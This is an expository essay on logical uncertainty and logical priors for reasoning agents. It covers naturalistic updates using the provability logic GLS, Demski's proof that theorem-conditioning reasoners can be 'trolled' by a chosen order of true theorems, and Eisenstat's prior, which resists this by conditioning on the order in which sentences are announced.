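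Slepnev concluded, to his surprise, that consistency seems to require a permanent "logical prior", under which the agent keeps caring about worlds it has proved impossible. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, the source of the puzzle, Wei Dai had already asked how far such a rule should go, and whether an agent should honour a deal it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

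A reader of Slepnev's post objected that the digit version may not be well defined. If the digit is one, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after verifying that it was zero, and no correct calculation could verify that. A coin doesn't raise this problem, because it could have landed the other way. Someone in the discussion suggested that Omega should use whichever prediction has the shorter proof, but another commenter doubted that agents should lose money just because a fact about pi has a short proof.

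Demski also recalled an argument by Garrabrant for paying. Omega has to simulate the agent to find out what it would do, so an agent that has just proved the digit is zero might be inside the simulation, where its reasoning has been tampered with. It should then act on the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

Agents of this kind follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its original prior and keeps to it whatever it later learns, but they can still benefit from calculation. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a design, worked out with Christiano, in which the agent chooses a program to run rather than an answer. If someone offers an ordinary bet on the digit, the best program calculates the digit and bets accordingly. In the mugging, the best program pays no matter what the calculation shows.

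The design needs a prior that assigns nonzero probability to impossible worlds. Slepnev and Christiano used a weighted collection of theories, some of them inconsistent, such as PA with the added axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even. They estimated what followed from each theory by sampling valid proofs at random.

### Conditioning on the existence of a proof

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski set out to build a better prior for the same purpose. An updateless agent judges a policy by averaging over every case its prior allows, including the case where someone proves x. Demski wanted the probabilities within that case to match the beliefs the agent would hold after proving x itself. If they match, and nothing like Omega links that case to others, the policy chosen in advance should be close to the one the better-informed agent would choose. Learning x would then no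 longer lead the agent to reject its earlier plans.

The event to condition on is therefore that PA proves x, or □x. Stated for a single sentence, the requirement is

P(x | □x) = 1 for every theorem x.

Demski called this a *naturalistic logical update*. His definition uses finite sets of sentences where PA proves that exactly one sentence in the set is true. When the reasoner learns that such a proof exists, its probabilities for the sentences in the set must add up to 1. The two versions are equivalent if the prior is propositionally coherent, meaning that it respects "and", "or" and "not". Demski also required coherence, because without it the order in which the reasoner conditions on several facts can change the result.

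For example, the prior allows a reasoner to give x a probability of 0.6 and y a probability of 0.3 when it hasn't noticed that PA proves "if x then y". Once the reasoner conditions on the existence of a proof, "if x then y" has probability 1, so x can no longer be more probable than y. Conditioning also determines how far each probability moves.

The update is "naturalistic" in the sense that a proof counts the same whoever finds it. The agent's own theorem prover is a machine in the world like any other, except that the agent knows exactly what the prover has done. If a message makes it 95% likely that an outside program has proved a theorem x, the agent should give x a probability of at least 0.95.

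This removes the paradox of ignorance. Whenever the machine finds that a number has the property, we can turn its calculation into a proof in PA. The weak agent conditions on the existence of that proof when it hears the report, and the strong agent does so when it finds the proof on its own. If twenty cases bring the weak agent to 0.89, they also bring the strong agent to 0.89, probably sooner.

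One commenter found it suspicious to condition on a statement's provability instead of its truth. Demski replied that an updateless agent would not endorse conditioning on the statement itself. When the agent makes its plans, it does not yet trust whatever its later self may prove, so it would modify itself to remove an update that assumed that trust. He later called this whole approach "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*.

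The analogy with a speaker's report is also incomplete. □x means that a proof of x exists among infinitely many possible proofs. A reasoner that finds one also learns that its search reached x at this point rather than some other theorem, and the naturalistic update leaves that out.

### A logic for truths about provability

No algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems, so Demski looked for a prior that accepts "if x is provable then x" for every sentence x. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only when it already proves x, so Demski took these implications from a logic called GLS.

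GLS extends GL, the standard logic of provability, named after Gödel and Löb. The formulas of GL contain letters, the ordinary logical connectives and □. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem written as a formula:

□(□A → A) → □A

GL also has a rule called *necessitation*, by which □A is a theorem of GL whenever A is. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves it for every way of replacing the letters with arithmetical sentences.

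*Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic* (Kashima and Kato, 2023) defines GLS by taking as axioms the theorems of GL and □A → A for every formula A, with only one inference rule, which derives B from A and "if A then B". The theorems of GLS are the formulas that are true of the whole numbers whichever sentences of arithmetic replace their letters. Every instance of □A → A is among them, although PA cannot prove most of these instances.

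GLS can't include necessitation. With that rule, □(□x → x) would follow from □x → x. Löb's axiom would then give □x, and □x → x would give x, for any x, including 0 = 1. The rule is safe in GL because every theorem of GL is provable in PA. A theorem of GLS is true but may not be provable in PA, so the same statement with □ in front might not be true.

Demski argued that GL itself would not have worked. In GL, □x is consistent with not-x, so learning that PA proves x would not force the reasoner to believe x. He also argued that necessitation would make the reasoner believe that everything true is provable. This second argument is doubtful, because necessitation applies to theorems of GL, and checking guesses for consistency with GL does not make them theorems.

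An algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GLS, although no algorithm can do this for PA. If a formula is not a theorem of GL, some finite branching diagram provides a counterexample, and the formula's length limits how deep the search for one must go. Kashima and Kato point out that GLS reduces to GL. To test a formula in GLS, one lists the finitely many parts of it that have the form □A and checks whether the formula follows in GL from the corresponding sentences □A → A. For "PA does not prove 0 = 1", the only such sentence is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and the formula follows at once. GLS therefore proves that PA is consistent, which neither PA nor GL can do, by Gödel's second theorem.

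### Sampling a computable prior

Demski's construction again draws sentences at random, but uses GLS to test them.

1. Fix a probability distribution that gives every sentence of arithmetic some chance of selection, and draw from it repeatedly.
2. After each draw, combine the new sentence with those already kept. Replace everything except the logical connectives and □ with letters, so that a claim about a digit of pi, for example, becomes a bare letter.
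3. Reject the new sentence if GLS refutes the combination. Otherwise keep it.
4. Let P(x) be the probability that the growing collection eventually includes x.

A computer can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. At every stage, at least one of x and not-x is consistent with the sentences kept so far, because those sentences are consistent with each other. Each has a fixed, positive chance of coming up on the next draw, so the process is certain to settle x eventually. If x and not-x each have a chance of at least 0.01 per draw, the probability that x is still unsettled after 460 draws is below 0.01. An algorithm can follow the possible sequences of draws until the total probability of those that leave x unsettled is as small as required.

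The naturalistic update, P(x | □x) = 1, follows because GLS proves □x → x. A collection that contains □x can therefore never accept not-x. It must eventually contain either x or not-x, so it contains x.

The prior does not have to assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA, which would be impossible for computable beliefs. GLS represents most arithmetical facts as bare letters, and their probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 until the reasoner learns of a proof. The collections therefore include worlds where the millionth binary digit of pi is zero and worlds where it is one, as the mugging requires.

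A reasoner can be certain of □x → x for every x without contradicting Löb's theorem, because the theorem limits what PA can prove about PA, and these beliefs are not theorems of PA. □ always means provability in PA, not certainty under the prior, so the reasoner trusts PA without claiming that everything it believes is provable.

### Failed searches and convergence

Demski acknowledged that the prior has no good way to learn from an unsuccessful search for a proof. If a reasoner looks for a proof of x for a long time and finds none, x should usually become less likely. Suppose x has probability 0.5, and □ₙx, the statement that x has a proof of length at most n, has probability 0.2. If such a proof would make x certain, then by conservation of expected evidence, a failed search should lower the probability of x to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.375.

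Demski's prior obeys the arithmetic of conservation of expected evidence, but it has no constraint relating □ₙx to x, because GLS has no symbol for proofs of limited length. A short proof of x therefore need not raise the probability of x, and the absence of one need not lower it. Demski suggested requiring "if □ₙx then x" for every n, but he did not show that the prior would still be computable. Computing it requires an algorithm that decides consistency, and he had one only for GLS itself.

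Demski also had no proof that the probabilities would converge to coherent values as the reasoner conditioned on more and more theorems. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* later showed that some orders of proofs prevent this convergence.

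## How true theorems in a chosen order can push beliefs anywhere

A reasoner that conditions on theorems may end up with different beliefs depending on which theorems it sees first. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proved that, for a broad class of priors, someone who reveals only true theorems in a suitable order can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence as close to 0 as they like, then as close to 1, and repeat this forever. Demski calls this person a troll and the reasoner *trollable*.

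### A true implication that misleads

The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner that conditions on theorems themselves, not on their provability. Its probabilities P are computable and propositionally coherent, and they give no theorem probability zero, which Demski calls weak non-dogmatism.

Let x be the sentence the troll wants to discredit, and let t be a theorem whose proof the reasoner has not seen. The troll shows the reasoner x → t ("if x then t"), which is a theorem because t is one. Suppose the reasoner had thought x and t were independent, each with probability 1/2.

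| Case | At first | After learning x → t | After also learning t |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x true, t false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, t true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x false, t false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Probability of x** | **1/2** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

The implication rules out one of the two cases in which x is true and neither of the cases in which x is false, so x becomes less probable. This update obeys conservation of expected evidence. As far as the reasoner knew, x → t had a 1/4 chance of being false, which would have made x certain, and a 3/4 chance of being true, which lowers x to 1/3. The average, weighted by these chances, is 1/2. But t is a theorem, so the implication could not have been false, and the troll knew this.

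The trick works only while the troll withholds t. Learning t would return the probability of x to 1/2, because it also rules out the case where x and t are both false.

### Finding a theorem the reasoner doubts

Showing x → t multiplies the odds of x by P(t | x). If x is true, the implication holds exactly when t does, which has probability P(t | x). If x is false, the implication holds automatically. The troll therefore needs a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2, and one must exist because P is computable.

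1. Suppose P(t | x) were above 0.6 for every theorem t. It would then be below 0.4 for every anti-theorem, and computable probabilities cannot separate the two sets in this way.
2. So some theorem t₁ has P(t₁ | x) no higher than 0.6. Unless this probability is already 0, the same argument works for probabilities conditional on "x and t₁". It gives a theorem t₂ whose probability, given x and t₁, is also no higher than 0.6.
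3. The sentence "t₁ and t₂" is a theorem, and its probability given x is at most 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

Demski's proof sets the threshold at exactly 1/2 and stops after one round. But a separating algorithm has to halt on every sentence, and calculating a probability to limited accuracy doesn't always show whether it is 1/2 or slightly higher. The second round avoids this problem.

Suppose x starts at probability 0.5, or odds of 1:1. One implication lowers the odds to 1:2 or less, so the probability of x is at most 1/3. The reasoner's new probabilities are still computable and coherent, and every theorem still has a positive probability, because the conjunction of any theorem with the one just shown is itself a theorem and so had a positive probability before the update. The troll can therefore repeat the trick with a new t. After ten steps the odds are at most 1:1,024, and the probability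 of x is less than 0.001.

To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same method on not-x. The troll picks a theorem t that the reasoner doubts when supposing that x is false, and shows the reasoner "if not x, then t". Each such theorem at least doubles the odds of x, so twenty are enough to move them from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1, a probability above 0.999. Everything the troll has stated is true, and none of it bears on whether x is true.

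The factor of 1/2 isn't special. In the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a reader pointed out that if the troll can't find a theorem with that large an effect, trolling becomes slower but doesn't stop. The troll can also go faster by joining fourteen theorems found by the method above into one whose probability given x is below 0.001. A single implication can then have the same effect as ten.

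### The axiom of choice

Demski compares the trick to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice states that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. It implies that a solid ball can be split into as few as five pieces and reassembled, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds the axiom plausible and the doubling of a ball absurd may well become less confident in the axiom after learning of this proof.

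Another theorem can push belief back up. Wagon (2017), in *It Is Best to Accept the Banach-Tarski Paradox*, defends the axiom partly by arguing that the alternative is strange too. The natural way to avoid the paradox is to assume instead that every set of real numbers has a well-defined size (Lebesgue measure). He and Taylor drew attention to a result of Mycielski and Sierpiński that, under this assumption, the real numbers can be divided into more non-empty classes than there are real numbers, which Wagon compares to having more teams than players.

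Someone who learned only the first result would lean against the axiom of choice, and someone who learned only the second would lean towards it. Still, a mathematician has some reason to respond to these results. Banach–Tarski depends on a choice principle, so if the doubling of a ball is absurd, that counts against the axiom. The troll's t, by contrast, is provable with or without x, and the reasoner counts t against x only because it hasn't yet recognised t as a theorem.

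### When the reasoner updates on provability

Demski's own prior conditions on □t, the statement that t has a proof, and uses the logic GLS to keep "if t is provable then t" certain. He showed that a troll can still manipulate this prior by targeting ◊x, the statement that PA does not refute x. Since GLS includes "if not-x is provable then not-x", x can't be more probable than ◊x, so pushing the probability of ◊x towards 0 also pushes the probability of x towards 0.

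The troll again picks a theorem y and reveals that x → y is provable. If ◊x is false, PA proves not-x, so it also proves that x implies anything. □(x → y) therefore has probability 1 in that case, and the update multiplies the odds of ◊x by P(□(x → y) | ◊x). As before, the troll needs a theorem y that makes this probability small.

Demski looks for one indirectly, through a lemma stating that for some theorem y, P(◊y | ◊x) is at most 1/2. This would be enough, because ◊x and □(x → y) together imply ◊y. But the proof fails in one of its two cases, where some anti-theorem c has P(◊c | ◊x) above 1/2. The denial of ◊c is □¬c, so □¬c has probability below 1/2 given ◊x. Demski then wrongly concludes that ◊¬c is no more probable than □¬c. If PA proves ¬c, then ¬c is consistent with PA, so □¬c implies ◊¬c, and ◊¬c may be far more probable than □¬c.

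The lemma can fail, for example, for a reasoner that gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that PA proves only what the provability logic GL proves, and otherwise follows Demski's prior. On that hypothesis PA refutes hardly anything, so for any x that GL doesn't refute, P(◊y | ◊x) is at least 0.9 for every theorem y.

The trolling theorem survives, because the separation argument works directly on the number the troll cares about. If PA proved both x → y and x → not-y, it would prove not-x. Given ◊x, then, at most one of these two implications is provable, and

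P(□(x → y) | ◊x) + P(□(x → ¬y) | ◊x) ≤ 1

Suppose the first term were above 0.6 for every theorem y. It would then be below 0.4 for every anti-theorem, which is impossible for the same reason as before. So some theorem y brings it to 0.6 or less, and a second round brings it to 0.36 or less. The sceptical reasoner in the counterexample is especially easy to troll, because it considers PA very unlikely to prove x → y for any interesting y.

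Conditioning on provability protects a few sentences from the troll. When the reasoner conditions on theorems directly, the troll can move any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. When the reasoner conditions on provability instead, the troll can push x down only if the reasoner thinks PA might refute x, and up only if it thinks PA might prove x. For example, PA can't settle the sentence "PA is inconsistent", but GLS refutes it, so a reasoner that respects GLS gives it probability 0 whatever the troll does. Demski therefore judged direct updates "a little worse".

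### Beliefs that never settle

To keep a belief moving forever, the troll needs a sentence u that no theorem ever settles for the reasoner. However many true theorems the reasoner has seen, it must still assign positive probability to both □u and □¬u.

Such a sentence exists, again because of inseparability. Suppose there were none. Then for any x, an algorithm could go through the theorems of PA until the ones it had found reduced either □x or □¬x to probability 0. If □x went to 0, x could not be a theorem, because theorems always keep a positive probability of being provable. If □¬x went to 0, x could not be an anti-theorem. The search would end for every x, so it would separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which is impossible. This argument requires an algorithm that can tell whether a probability is exactly 0. One exists for Demski's prior, because a sentence has probability 0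 only if GLS refutes it.

In round n, the troll can now show theorems that lower the probability of u until it is below 1/n, and then theorems that raise it until it is above 1 − 1/n. Over the rounds, the probability swings ever closer to 0 and to 1 in turn, so it never converges. Demski's schedule instead halves the odds n times and then doubles them n times. This is less reliable, because a step that at least halves the odds may reduce them by more than half, and the doublings might not make up the loss.

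The troll's strategy still works if the reasoner also receives every theorem of PA from an honest source, because the troll can fit each round between two honest reports. By then the reasoner will have learned some of the theorems the troll was holding back, but at any stage it has seen only finitely many, and there are always others it doubts.

Even if opinions about undecidable sentences hardly matter, the troll can also distort beliefs about sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute. Demski pointed out that it can act before the proof arrives. If the shortest proof of x is very long, the reasoner may spend most of the wait almost certain that x is false, and any decision it makes in the meantime will reflect that belief.

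### Predicting the troll

Demski at first hoped to find a prior vulnerable only to trolls with more computing power than the reasoner, though he thought this unlikely. If a reasoner can foresee that the troll will show x → y, it should already give that implication a high probability, and seeing it should hardly change its beliefs. In May 2016 he showed that this hope fails against even a very simple troll.

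This troll knows nothing about the reasoner's beliefs. It lists the theorems of PA in some fixed order, y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., and shows the reasoner x → y₁, then x → y₂, then x → y₃, and so on. Each implication x → yₙ multiplies the odds of x by the probability the reasoner gave to yₙ, supposing x and having seen the earlier implications. If the reasoner is a good predictor, these factors will be close to 1, but the odds of x still tend to zero if the product of the factors does.

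The product depends on how quickly the reasoner learns the pattern. If the factors are 1 − 1/2², 1 − 1/3², 1 − 1/4² and so on, the product never falls below 1/2, and the troll can at most halve the odds. If they are 1 − 1/2, 1 − 1/3, 1 − 1/4 and so on, the product after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. In both cases the reasoner's confidence in each new implication approaches certainty, but in the second it does so too slowly to stop the product from going to zero.

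No computable and coherent reasoner can learn fast enough. The product of the first n factors is the probability of "y₁ and … and yₙ" given x. The separation argument gives a first theorem with probability at most 0.6 given x, then another with probability at most 0.6 given x and the first, and so on. The troll lists every theorem, so its list eventually includes the first k of these, and by then the product is at most 0.6ᵏ. Since this holds for every k, the product goes to zero. The repaired lemma gives the same result for updates on provability.

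Demski reached this conclusion by a slightly different route. If the product stayed above zero, the prior would give a positive probability to some collection of consistent labellings that mark every sentence true or false and every theorem of PA true. A theorem by Jockusch and Soare, recounted in Bienvenu and Porter's *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), rules this out by showing that no algorithm, even one that can toss coins, has a positive probability of producing such a labelling. For any computable prior, Bienvenu and Porter's results also give a computable bound on how quickly the probability of getting the first n labels right falls to zero.

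Coin tosses can sometimes let a program do what no deterministic algorithm can. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial theory that no deterministic algorithm can consistently complete. A program can complete it with 99% probability, though, by choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs. Levin notes that this cannot work for PA.

So a single, easily predicted troll defeats every prior of this kind, even if the reasoner has much more computing power than the troll. Demski lists three ways out:

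- The prior can be uncomputable. An ideal reasoner that knew every theorem in advance would have nothing to learn from the troll.
- The reasoner can be worse at prediction. Many ideal predictors become certain of a regular pattern quickly enough to keep the product above zero. A coherent prior has to give up this ability, at least for the troll's sequence on the supposition that x is true.
- The probabilities can be incoherent, so that the reasoner expects the troll's next implication without respecting all its logical connections to x and to the theorems.

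A reasoner can still block a troll by proving the theorems first, but only if it would have proved them anyway. If it already knows y₁₀₀ when the troll shows x → y₁₀₀, it has nothing to update on. If it instead predicts what the troll will show next and proves that implication first, it sees the implications in the troll's order, and its beliefs move just as they would have if the troll had shown them.

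### Why Bayesian convergence theorems do not apply

These results may seem to contradict Lévy's Upward Theorem, which *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) calls one of the cornerstones of Bayesian epistemology. The theorem implies that as a Bayesian agent makes more observations, its estimate of a quantity will converge to the true value with probability one, provided that the observations would eventually settle that value.

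The probability in this guarantee is the reasoner's own. The reasoner is certain that its beliefs will not swing forever, and it gives probability zero to the troll's endless run of true implications. It also gives probability zero to the consistent completions of PA, which are the complete accounts of arithmetic that agree with PA.

Huttegger and colleagues make this more precise by showing that, for suitable quantities, convergence occurs exactly when the facts are *algorithmically random* relative to the prior. Roughly, this means that the facts pass every computable test for being a typical outcome. It follows from Bienvenu and Porter's work that no consistent completion of PA is random in this sense for any computable prior, because the theorems of arithmetic are too highly structured to be typical under such a prior.

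Demski mentions a related result that someone described to him as "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". Suppose a reasoner's penalty on each theorem is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave beforehand, so that confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The total penalty is then the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to all the theorems together. That probability goes to zero, so the total penalty grows without limit. This happens whatever order the theorems come in, whereas trolling depends on the order.

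### Misleading oneself

Demski was more worried that a reasoner might troll itself than that an adversary would feed it theorems. The reasoner's own proof search also filters the theorems it sees, and he had no proof that its beliefs would converge under any order. The troll stands for a bad search order, and if such orders exist, a reasoner needs some principle for deciding what to prove next.

A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested that the theorem prover could balance its output by always following "if x then y" with "if not x, then y". The probability of x might still move, but perhaps only within a limited range. Together, the two implications are equivalent to y, so learning both multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x)/P(y | not-x). This ratio is 1 if the reasoner thought x and y were independent, as in the table above.

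Otherwise, the odds change, and the argument doesn't ensure that these changes cancel out. A search might happen to find a long run of theorems that the reasoner considers unlikely if x is true, followed by a long run of the opposite kind. This could cause large swings that nobody intended. Balancing the implications removes the simplest trick but doesn't guarantee convergence. Demski's theorems show that some orders are bad, but they don't show how often an ordinary search would produce one.

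They also put two of Demski's aims in conflict. He had wanted Bayesian updates on proofs because an agent that changed its beliefs in some other way might want to rewrite itself. But the agent that made Bayesian updates was easier to mislead than the one that didn't. At first he found this "concerning but not yet totally damning".

By June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he had become more critical of his prior, which solved the two-update problem but gave up almost every other property that researchers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. He also thought he had misjudged what consistency over time requires. He had assumed that an agent can endorse its later plans only if its later beliefs match its present conditional probabilities. But an agent that cannot predict how its later self will respond to a proof may be able to trust that response even if its present conditional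 probabilities don't match it.

### Leaving out the source

Someone at MIRI, whose name Demski did not remember, objected on different grounds that the trolled reasoner ignores where its information comes from. Suppose a person pulls coloured balls out of a ball pit and shows them to an observer. The observer's conclusion about the mix of colours should depend on whether the person picks balls at random or prefers certain colours. Similarly, a reasoner that expects a troll to present evidence against x should not change its mind when the evidence arrives, unless the evidence is surprisingly strong.

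This is the rule of conditioning on claims-X, applied to mathematics. In the example with four equally likely cases, if the reasoner knows that the troll shows x → t only when t is a theorem, then seeing the implication reveals t and leaves the probability of x at 1/2. The trick works on a reasoner that learns "x → t is true", but not on one that learns "this troll chose to show x → t" and knows how the troll chooses.

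This objection still applies to Demski's result about predictable trolls. Even if the reasoner is excellent at predicting which implications are provable, it conditions only on the implication, not on the troll's decision to show it.

Reading the proof could also help, because a proof of x → t that first establishes t contains t as one of its lines. A reasoner that updated on every line would learn t, and the implication would then have no further effect. Demski's reasoner learns only that some proof exists. He acknowledged that moving from "the agent sees a proof" to □ was perhaps a mistake, and he reported Miëtek Bak's suggestion to use a logic with statements of the form "p is a proof of s", where p names a particular proof.

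Demski found the ball-pit objection reasonable but had no good way to model the troll's choices. The reasoner would need a probability for each theorem the troll might show at each step, and these probabilities would have to remain computable and fit its beliefs about the theorems themselves. *An Untrollable Mathematician* later described the remaining question as whether some other side information could save the Bayesian reasoner. Eisenstat found that the position of each sentence in the sequence is enough.

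## A prior that models the order in which statements arrive

Sam Eisenstat's prior applies the rule of conditioning on claims-X to logic. The reasoner learns that a sentence s was the nth sentence announced, whether by a speaker or by its own proof search, instead of learning that s is true. To update on this, the reasoner needs a probability for each sentence the source might announce at each step. It gets these probabilities by assuming that the source picks sentences at random.

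### Announcements as random draws

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the construction from Eisenstat's notes. It reuses the sampling scheme of Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012).

1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive weight. One common choice makes longer sentences lighter, halving the weight for each extra symbol.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, without end.
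3. Reject any draw that contradicts the sentences kept so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The sentences that survive form a sequence S₁, S₂, S₃, ...
4. The prior probability of x is the chance that x appears somewhere in this sequence.
5. When the source announces s as its nth sentence, condition on Sₙ = s.

The first four steps are Demski's old scheme with a weaker test in step 3. The original test required full logical consistency, which no algorithm can check. Eisenstat added the fifth step.

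This step also removes the two-update problem. In the earlier example with five sentences, conditioning on p gave q a probability of 0.74, while making p an axiom gave 0.67. If the reasoner instead conditions on p having come first, the remaining draws proceed as if p were an axiom, so q has probability 0.67 by either method.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the announced sentences have not settled x, meaning that "and", "or" and "not" do not let the reasoner derive x or not-x from them. Let Z be the total weight of all sentences that step 3 would still accept. The next sentence is then x with probability μ(x)/Z. Since Z is at most 1, this is at least μ(x). The same argument gives not-x a probability of at least μ(¬x), and the two probabilities sum to 1, so

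μ(x) ≤ P(x | everything announced so far) ≤ 1 − μ(¬x)

The argument does not depend on the order of the announcements. If x and not-x each have weight 0.01, no troll can push x below 0.01 or above 0.99 without settling whether x is true.

A slightly larger pool shows how this stops the troll. It contains 100 statements with weight 0.01 each, namely x, 49 theorems, and the negations of all 50. The implications the troll will use must also be in the pool, but their weight can be negligible. Before any announcements, x and the theorems are independent and each has probability 1/2.

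The troll announces "if x then t₁". The next relevant draw is equally likely to be x, not-x, t₁ or not-t₁. Drawing x makes x true, while drawing not-x or not-t₁ makes it false. Drawing t₁ leaves x equally likely to be true or false. The probability of x is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8. After k such implications, the same kind of calculation gives x a probability of (1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1).

| Implications announced | Probability of x, conditioning on their truth | Probability of x, conditioning on their positions |
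|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 49 | under 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.02 |

Each implication adds one more sentence that would refute x if it came up. But the weights of all sentences sum to 1, and x always has its own chance of coming up next, so there is a limit to how far the implications can lower x's probability. A reasoner that conditions on truth alone has no such limit.

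### Why beliefs settle

Eisenstat showed that x does not swing between 0.01 and 0.99 forever, which the floor alone would allow. The simplest version of the argument uses an idea from a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

Suppose x has weight 0.01. Some finite set of sentences, including x and not-x, has all but 0.0001 of the total weight. The chance that a sentence outside this set is drawn before x is 0.0001/0.0101, or just under 1%. When x is drawn, the reasoner either keeps it or rejects it because earlier sentences contradict it. Both outcomes settle x, so the reasoner is at least 99% sure that sentences in the finite set will settle x before any outside sentence is drawn.

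If the set has m sentences, there are at most 2ᵐ ways to label them true or false. Announcements can rule out labellings but never restore them, so after some point no more are ruled out. From then on, the probabilities of the possible draws from the set stay fixed, and only the 1% chance of an outside sentence coming first can still vary. The probability of x therefore can't move by more than 0.01 again. A larger set gives a limit of 0.001, and so on, so the probability converges. The troll may announce a new link between x and some sentence y outside the set, but this hardly matters, because the reasoner expects x to be settled before y comes up.

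The order in which sentences are announced doesn't affect the limiting probabilities. If the announced sentences contradict a labelling, some finite set of them does, and every sentence in that set eventually arrives whatever the order. The same announcements therefore leave the same labellings and the same final probabilities. This partly answers Demski's worry that a reasoner might mislead itself by choosing badly what to prove next, since a bad order can only delay the right beliefs.

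If the source eventually announces every theorem of PA, every theorem ends up with probability 1, and the limit is a distribution over complete, consistent extensions of PA. No algorithm can compute this limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that an algorithm can at best approach probabilities that respect everything PA proves, without indicating at any step how close it is. They consider such probabilities useless to finite reasoners. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids part of this objection because its beliefs at each moment are computable, but it cannot in general tell when they are close to their limits.

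Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring less of a computable reasoner, perhaps only that it be certain of B once it has learned A and "if A then B". Eisenstat's prior meets this condition, but so does every propositionally coherent prior, including those that a troll can push anywhere. So how the reasoner updates must also matter.

### Computing the probabilities

An algorithm needs μ(s) and Z to find the chance that s comes next. It can estimate Z by listing sentences until the total weight of the remaining ones is negligible, and using a truth table to check whether each listed sentence contradicts the announced ones. To find the probability of x, it follows the possible sequences of draws, as with Demski's GLS prior. The amount of computation is again predictable, because x and not-x each keep a minimum chance of being drawn.

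The calculation is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. A truth table for sentences with m separate parts has 2ᵐ rows, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

### Sentences the floor hardly protects

Because the weights sum to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one-millionth or more. Every other sentence has a floor below one-millionth, which a patient troll can exploit.

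Suppose x and not-x each have weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the floor is about 10⁻³⁰. The troll picks ten theorems that are much heavier than x, each with the same weight as its negation, and announces that x implies each of them. The reasoner gives each theorem an even chance and expects all ten to be settled long before x or not-x comes up. For x to be true, all ten must turn out true and x must then come up before not-x. The probability of this is 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005, which is lower than the 0.001 the reasoner would have reached by conditioning on truth.

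The troll can now announce the ten theorems themselves, which returns the probability of x to 0.5. It then takes ten new theorems and announces that not-x implies each of them, which raises the probability to 0.9995. Each swing uses up some theorems, and only finitely many sentences are heavier than x, so the swings must eventually die out, as the convergence proof requires. But the troll has more theorems to use against a lighter sentence.

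For any range short of certainty, such as 0.001 to 0.999, the floor and ceiling guarantee protection to only finitely many sentences. This is awkward for a family of related sentences, such as one with a sentence for each whole number stating that the number has some property. The choice of μ determines which finitely many cases the guarantee covers, even if nothing in arithmetic sets those cases apart.

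### A fixed idea of the source

The reasoner now conditions on what the source announced, as the rule for filtered evidence requires. But it considers only one possible filter, random draws from μ, and never revises this assumption. It resists the troll because it wrongly treats the troll's choices as random. In the ball-pit example, after a hundred blue balls in a row, it would still expect the next one to follow its original guess about the colours.

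Unlike the buyer who listened to the clever arguer, Eisenstat's reasoner can't learn from silence. If x and not-x each have weight 0.01, the reasoner is 99% sure that the next 230 announcements will settle x. After a million announcements that do not settle it, the reasoner is still 99% sure that the next 230 will. If PA leaves x undecided and the source announces only theorems, this expectation is wrong every time. The reasoner also learns nothing from the order of the announcements, because the test in step 3 depends only on which sentences have arrived.

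Patterns in the content hardly help either. Suppose the source reports that 1 has some property, then 2, and so on up to a million. If μ gives every sentence the same weight as its counterpart with "1,000,001 has the property" swapped for its denial, the probability that 1,000,001 has the property stays at 0.5.

Stating the general law as a separate sentence doesn't help much. In the pool with 49 theorems, let x be the law and the theorems its cases. Announcing that the law implies each case lowers the probability of x to 0.02, and announcing all the cases brings it back to 0.5. Confirming the cases can't raise it above 0.5, however many there are. In the example used for the paradox of ignorance, by contrast, twenty favourable reports raised the weaker agent's probability from 0.5 to 0.89.

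The reasoner can't apply a statistical law properly even when the source announces it. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, describes this fault in Demski's original scheme and credits Christiano with noticing it. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90 of 100 unrelated claims are true. Each claim and its negation are equally likely to come up, so the scheme in effect tosses a fair coin for each of about the first 20 claims. By then about ten are false, and the remaining 80 must be true. Short claims have more weight and tend to come up first, so a claim much shorter than the rest gets a probability near 0.5, when it should get 0.9 because only its length sets it apart. Eisenstat's prior has the same fault, because his update treats every announcement as an addition to the axioms, as Hahn treats the law.

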